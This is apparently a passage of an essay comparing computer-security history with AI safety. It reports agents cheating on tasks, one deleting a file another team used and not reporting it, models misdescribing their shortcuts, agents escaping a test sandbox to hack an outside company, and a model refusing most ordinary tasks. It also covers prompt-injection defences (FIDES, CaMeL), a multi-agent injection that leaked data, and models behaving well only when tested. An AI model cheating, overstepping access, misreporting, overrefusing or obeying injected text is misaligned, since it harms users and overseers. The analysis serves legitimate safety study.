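Microsoft tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of planted attacks. Against an unprotected agent using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 152 attacks succeeded, while none succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each system completed when not under attack. "Simple labels" means the whole conversation becomes untrusted once the agent reads anything untrusted.

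| Setting | Unprotected | Simple labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Simple labels on an AI agent work like ADEPT-50's high-water mark, which locked Pentagon staff out of their own files. After the agent reads one outside message, it can't act. FIDES avoids some of this by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation, but it still couldn't do about two-fifths of the tasks that the unprotected agent could.

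Most of the failures Costa and colleagues examined were intentional. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as to pay a bill, and an attack also tries to make the agent follow instructions in a file. Officers in the Navy's message experiment had a similar problem when they wanted to quote from a Secret message in an unclassified reply. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up the names of stored texts. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

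The perfect score against attacks somewhat overstates how well the defence would work in practice. Microsoft's researchers labelled a type of data untrusted if AgentDojo used it for an attack, but a company protecting a real agent would not know in advance which types attackers would use.

Other papers have tested CaMeL, with varying results. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that it completed 67 to 71 percent of AgentDojo's banking tasks without its policy checks and 37.5 percent with them. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The losses are smaller with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, tested five models on a different benchmark with the policy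 checks off. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

People tend to get around controls that stop them from working. Schaefer recalls that on the time-sharing system he used before ADEPT-50, he and his colleagues modified the running operating system so that their programs would run sooner. If security checks stop an office worker's agent from paying a bill, the worker may switch to an agent without them.

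### Better designs and old leaks

Garby and colleagues also built an agent whose checks reduce task completion much less. With the checks on, it completed 75 percent of the banking tasks using either of two models, about as many as CaMeL completed with its own checks off. It resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The benchmark has only 16 banking tasks, so 75 percent is a rough figure.

Much of the improvement comes from exemptions. Before the planning model sees any outside data, it may approve a particular use of untrusted data, such as paying the bill in a certain file. These exemptions resemble the ones Bell and LaPadula gave to print spoolers, and carry a similar risk. Both successful attacks replaced the contents of a file the agent had approved. Without exemptions, the agent blocked this attack but completed only 62.5 percent of the tasks with one of the models.

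The program that runs this agent has a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference. Garby and colleagues found a kind of leak in CaMeL that J. S. Fenton described in 1974. For example, a program might write in a public note that a customer is rich, then change the note if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL labels the note secret only if the program changes it. If the balance is high, the note stays public and reveals that the customer is rich.

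CaMeL has another leak, outside the part that tracks data. When the policy blocks a program, an ordinary loop tries again. Whether the policy blocked the program can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker could repeat this to extract the whole secret. MITRE's demonstration kernel had a similar gap, because its security model didn't cover the disk quota.

Agents also give each other work, and a group of protected agents may not be secure. Daryl McCullough showed in the 1980s that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents handled it as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third. The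 third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the outsider. When the researchers sent instructions and data separately, no attack in their tests succeeded.

### Can training solve the problem?

Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions, and this has helped. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 36.1 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 without CaMeL, while none of 949 succeeded against the newer GPT-5.5. They warn that these were standard attacks, and that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in larger tests. Models can also be too cautious. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test.

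According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 97.13 percent of attacks hidden in outside material. This is good protection against a single attempt, but if each attempt had an independent 2.87 percent chance of success, an attacker who sent 50 emails would have a 77 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The Anderson panel had the same worry about attackers who can keep looking for a weak spot.

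More training doesn't always help, either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June. Training and outside checks work well together, since a model that seldom obeys an attacker leaves fewer attacks for the checks to stop.

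### Proving an AI system safe

CaMeL and FIDES restrict what an AI model can do without explaining how the AI model works. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which would go further and prove that an AI system is safe. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that world model.

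Williams-King and colleagues argue for this kind of approach from the history of computer security. Decades of patches and defences did not end memory errors in C, and they expect that fixing attacks on language models one at a time will fail in the same way. Testing has limits too, because some malware behaves innocently when it detects that an analyst is watching, and an AI system might do the same. They also point to NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines and reduced errors to 0.01 per thousand lines, or about four in the whole program, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 at the usual rate. The NASA example shows that careful, expensive development can prevent most errors, but it isn't evidence for proof in particular.

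Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, object that such methods work only if people can specify the danger in advance. A rule against emailing a certain file to outsiders is easy to write precisely, but nobody has a precise definition of harm. The model of the world is at least as difficult to build. Proving that an answer to a chemistry question is harmless would require the model to predict what the reader does next. The seL4 team could also compare its C code with a detailed design, whereas a language model consists of billions of numbers produced by training, with no design that specifies what each should do.

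The case for proof is much stronger for the gate between the model and its tools. Garby and colleagues have already produced such a proof for their agent, and using AI to write the proofs should reduce the work. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues in 2026 seem to have had similar targets in mind, since the agenda describes formal verification as a way to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission. They ranked formal verification ninth in importance and rules for what agents may do third. Formal verification was not among their six most cost-effective priorities. One of the agenda's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, so he could profit from both recommendations.

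### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two papers from November 2026 prove limits on what anyone can verify. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which ones may run. He studies three rules separately, and the simplest is that a program must never open a safe. One program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It obeys the rule only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim. A gatekeeper that could certify every program that obeys the rule could also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Watching programs run will, however, eventually catch every violation of this rule. The other two rules are that a program's output must not reveal a secret and that it must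 always answer eventually. For those, no method can certify every program that obeys the rule or confirm every violation.

Franco and Gershenson similarly prove that no method can always predict whether an agent that can write and run any program will run a dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but finding the answer may take far too long. They cite the 1976 proof about tables of permissions as an early result of this kind.

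These theorems still allow a proof that a particular agent follows a particular rule, and they allow a gatekeeper that refuses whenever it is unsure. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that doesn't have to classify every program can still work from a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs built to cause it rather than from typical ones, which is reassuring only if nobody is trying to fool the gatekeeper.

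The agent's tools also matter. The banking agent built by Garby and colleagues has eleven tools, such as one for sending money, and a gate can check each use. An agent that can run any code on an ordinary computer is much harder to check. The Ware report made the same distinction in 1970, between users who choose from a menu and users who write their own programs.

### Reach and aims

FIDES assumes an outside attacker and a model that is trying to do what the user asked. If the model has a different aim, the policy still limits which files it can open and where it can send them. But an agent that ranks job applicants needs permission to read the applications and write the ranking, so it can rank them dishonestly without breaking any access rule.

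Bell and LaPadula's rules had the same limit, since an officer who had read secrets could still repeat them to a spy. The armed forces dealt with that risk by vetting people. Developers test models before release, but a model that detected the test could behave well until testing ended.

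## What does the record suggest about preparing for AI risks before they appear?

The record suggests that describing an AI risk early does little good unless someone also finds, in time, a remedy that is practical for developers to adopt. Several people have drawn stronger lessons from computer security, some of which don't fit the history.

### Security by accident

elspood's *Security Mindset* (2022) is an essay by a professional who had spent over twenty years attacking and defending computers. elspood used to tell programmers that "security doesn't happen by accident", and asked them to think of at least three ways to abuse every feature they planned. The essay applies this to alignment, the work of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. In elspood's view, an AI will have every kind of failure that nobody has deliberately designed it to avoid.

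The history mostly supports this, with some exceptions. The Burroughs B5000 prevented data from being executed as code, apparently to catch ordinary mistakes, but the same protection would have stopped many later attacks.

elspood also warns against fixing examples instead of causes. One client had the same hole in its website every year. After each test it added a filter against the particular text elspood had used, and the next test got around the filter. The proper fix was to change how the site encoded whatever it displayed. elspood eventually found ways to make about 80 percent of web flaws impossible for programmers to introduce. Google's experience with memory-safe languages on Android supports this lesson well.

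Williams-King and colleagues compare AI safety training to adding security to a finished system, because developers do most of it after a model has already learned from a huge amount of text. Their example of such a system is internet routing, which still lets a dishonest network operator attract other people's traffic by announcing false routes. The Anderson panel went too far in thinking that nobody could add security afterwards. The NSA added SELinux to an existing operating system, and it now confines apps on billions of phones. Late additions have reduced harm without providing the guarantee the panel wanted.

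elspood found that support from an organisation's leaders, including what they rewarded, predicted its security flaws better than anything else. One employer threatened to fire any developer who closed a security report without fixing the flaw. This is one person's experience, but it fits Ross Anderson's argument that systems fail when the people guarding them don't pay for the failure.

### Does training have an adversary?

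Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that interviewed Schell in 2014. He argues that AI safety needs the "security mindset", the habit of asking how a design could fail instead of how it could work. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, from a website he helped to start, explains the difference with a comparison:

- A bridge builder has to find a design *d* such that *d* stays up.
- A security engineer has to find a design *d* such that, for every attack *a* that an opponent can think of, *d* survives *a*.

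Security is harder to achieve because it must hold against every possible attack. It is also harder to confirm, since a design that has survived every attack so far may still fail against the next one.

Arbital argues that a powerful AI creates a similar difficulty without any human enemy. Its example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a machine that always chooses the actions that bring the most reward. Hutter imagined people training the machine by controlling its reward, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking over that control. Before switching on such a machine, its designers would need to know that no action available to it would bring more reward than the ones they want.

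Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison with computer security in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He says machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a security system. Developers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model, or double its size, and it usually still works. By contrast, adding the salt (random characters) to a password after scrambling it, instead of before, makes the salt nearly useless.

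His main argument is that adversaries make computer security different from AI training. A defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will switch to the ones that work. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time, it should keep doing so, because nothing is trying to defeat it.

Training tries a huge number of behaviours and strengthens the ones that score well, so it may find any flaw in the scoring even though, as Pope rightly says, nobody is plotting against the training method. The Anderson panel attributed this kind of persistent search only to attackers.

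The value of a 99 percent success rate also depends on how often developers use the method and how bad a failure would be. If they train 50 powerful models and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. That may be acceptable if failures are mild and easy to notice, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic.

Pope and Yudkowsky agree that a misaligned AI, once it existed, could be an adversary. They disagree about how likely training is to produce one, and the history of computer security contains no evidence on that. Pope offers one small test of Yudkowsky's intuitions about machine learning. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a way of training AI to make images, did not work on the first try, but their inventor says they worked within a day.

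Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain more broadly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares rely on parables and analogies instead of evidence. Karger and Schell answered similar doubts about Multics by breaking into it. An analogy with computer security can suggest experiments to run on AI systems, but it can't replace them.

### A forecast from 2016

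At least one AI forecast is old enough to assess with the four questions. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five kinds of accident that AI systems might cause. In one, reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that gets points for seeing no mess might turn off its camera.

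They described the problem, though they were partly extrapolating from simple learning programs that had already done such things. Hay had also made a similar point about AIXI.

The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that reward hacking would become more common as AI systems and their tasks became more complex.

It has certainly become a practical problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of files, so it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and then finished without filing a report. These are some of the results, averaged over 25 scenarios:

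| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Rates from different tests are hard to compare. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1 percent of the successful attempts under ordinary instructions. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3 percent of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute treats its results as minimum estimates because its AI monitor may miss some cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the institute's tests took banned shortcuts. When the testers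 asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

The 2016 paper offered about ten possible remedies but did not claim to have a solution. One was the trip wire, a weakness that designers deliberately leave in place and monitor because a well-behaved system would not exploit it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses much the same idea to measure cheating, because human and AI judges can both be unreliable.

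Simple remedies help somewhat. Kouremetis found that the strictest instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more under at least one of the warnings, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the system that ran the test. The best scores in Gray Swan's table suggest that developers can do much better, at least on the kinds of cheating its test covers.

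Detected cheating could also fall simply because models have become better at hiding it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a hacking test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about banned actions and then took them anyway. A model whose output didn't include such concerns would be harder to catch.

**Did developers adopt the remedy in time?** They did so only partly. The forecasters were in a much better position than Schell had been, because Amodei and Olah co-founded Anthropic and could influence what a leading company built. Companies still sold agents that cheat, though most of the known harm so far has been minor. If a working remedy arrives before the harm becomes serious, this will compare very well with planted code, for which the first adequate defence came 31 years after the warning.

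### Who checks the companies?

Governments and companies have also begun setting up the kind of outside testing that the Orange Book required. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes agreements for US and UK government institutes to help test the company's most advanced models and assess their safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* argues that AI systems' abilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not, and calls for public, standardised testing tools.

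The Orange Book's distinction between a feature and assurance is also relevant to AI. A model may pass a test because it is well behaved, or only because it can't yet do much harm. In the second case, the result will stop being reassuring as models become more capable.

American officials are setting up a separate review of models before release. According to Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right*, a presidential order directs the NSA and other agencies to develop secret tests of models' ability to attack computers. The government would review models above a certain threshold, but only if their developers agree. Just Security argues that a voluntary system can't do the most important job, which is to bind unwilling developers.

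Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report that draws on seven American systems for enforcing security rules. They expect industry-run certification to have more lenient requirements, because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. But they think companies may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. The report is mainly about protecting AI models from theft and misuse, not testing what the models do.

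### Which Orange Book failures could return?

In 2025 Microsoft published eight case studies of testing in other fields, with an overview called *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. Stewart Baker (2025), a former general counsel of the NSA, wrote the one on cybersecurity. He says that setting standards and testing systems against them is still the closest thing anyone has to an answer, but has been "at best a partial success". According to Microsoft's overview, Baker compared the early choices behind a testing scheme to DNA, because they reflect their historical moment and are hard to undo. The Orange Book's single scale is a good example of such a choice.

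Evaluation could easily become too slow again. Gray Swan's tracker lists five new models from Google and OpenAI with dates between 10 and 18 November 2026, so a two-year evaluation would be out of date before it finished. Automatic tests avoid much of this delay because testers can rerun them on each new model. Reviews that depend on expert judgement will probably be slower.

AI evaluators could also test a model in a different setup from the one people use, as security evaluators did when they rated Windows NT without a network connection. A model may behave well in a chat window and badly once a customer gives it tools and passwords. Microsoft recommends testing both the model and the complete system around it.

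AI companies could choose lenient evaluators, as companies did under the Common Criteria. If they hire their own auditors, outsiders will find it hard to judge how strict those auditors are. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) says that the US review scheme has no established criteria for its "trusted partners" and lacks people with the expertise to catch errors. The Federation wants government-funded research centres to act as outside assessors. The new government tests are secret, whereas companies could read the Orange Book, although its text was vague. Some secrecy makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen.

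A standard can also become a goal in itself, as C2 did. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) discusses an Ohio law that protects businesses from some lawsuits after a breach if they follow a recognised set of security rules, such as NIST's. This gives businesses a reason to follow the rules, but less reason to do more. A comment on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* points out that standards spread good practice from the leading developers to the rest but seldom influence the leaders. C2 spread individual logins and audit logs in this way, but it did not improve the best systems.

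AI safety measures are less likely to lack customers than the Orange Book's security requirements were. Few businesses had a use for mandatory access controls, but nearly everyone who uses an AI agent wants it to do the job without cheating. Customers will pay much less to prevent failures they can't see, such as a model behaving differently during tests. The AI market also has fewer sellers, so a law could cover most of the leading American developers by regulating a handful of companies, whereas the Defense Department could only offer to buy secure computers. Such a law would not automatically cover Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

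Lipner calls the Orange Book a cautionary tale for people who want to mandate better security. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, is more hopeful. In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, she says that security "found its footing" by putting good practice into standards that could change. The Orange Book's managers refused to change a text they knew was wrong, which supports her emphasis on flexibility. But companies used the greater flexibility of the Common Criteria to write easy requirements for themselves.

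### Small failures and short deadlines

Security researchers learned from thousands of failures whose victims survived. elspood expected AI researchers to have few real examples to learn from, and thought the first serious one might be fatal. By 2026, AI researchers had many minor examples. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. Nobody has verified the reports. An AI model rated 79 percent of them as negligible or minor and 121 as severe.

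The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. Tech Policy Press reports that systems from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked outsiders during testing.

Small failures are most useful for preparing for large ones when the two are alike, as they often were in computer security. The Morris worm destroyed nothing, but the kinds of weakness it used later caused serious breaches. There is some evidence that the same is true of AI. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. However, a model that could tell minor tests from real opportunities to misbehave might behave well in all the tests. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute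 also warns that the same rate of cheating could do more harm as models become more capable.

Researchers may also have much less time. The first proof of a practical kernel came 36 years after the US military began paying for such work. If AI that could cause a catastrophe is only a year or two away, a remedy that needs decades of research will be too late unless AI greatly speeds up the research. The most useful remedies would then be those that already partly work and that a developer can turn on for every customer, as Google did with SELinux on Android. If such AI is twenty years away, slow, fundamental work would be much more valuable.

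Past attackers on computer systems were people, who worked slowly and risked arrest. A misaligned AI could run as thousands of copies, and its owner might already have given it access to important systems. But developers can put an AI in the same situation a thousand times, read its reasoning and retrain it, which the Air Force could never do with a suspected spy. However, if the AI has a problem, retraining might teach it to hide the problem instead of removing the problem.

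### The trouble with one field

Computer security is an unusually discouraging field to learn from, because attackers adapt to every defence. Someone who studied civil aviation or medicines instead would probably have more faith in testing. Microsoft's overview says strict testing before release gives strong assurance of safety in those fields, though it is expensive and slow to adapt. But the testing rules in those fields often followed well-documented failures, so they are not examples of preparing before a danger appeared either.

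Choosing forecasts in hindsight creates a similar bias. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is an obvious example in 2026 because its warning about reward hacking came true. A fairer test would collect every AI risk that researchers described in 2016, including the ones people have forgotten, and count how many became real problems.
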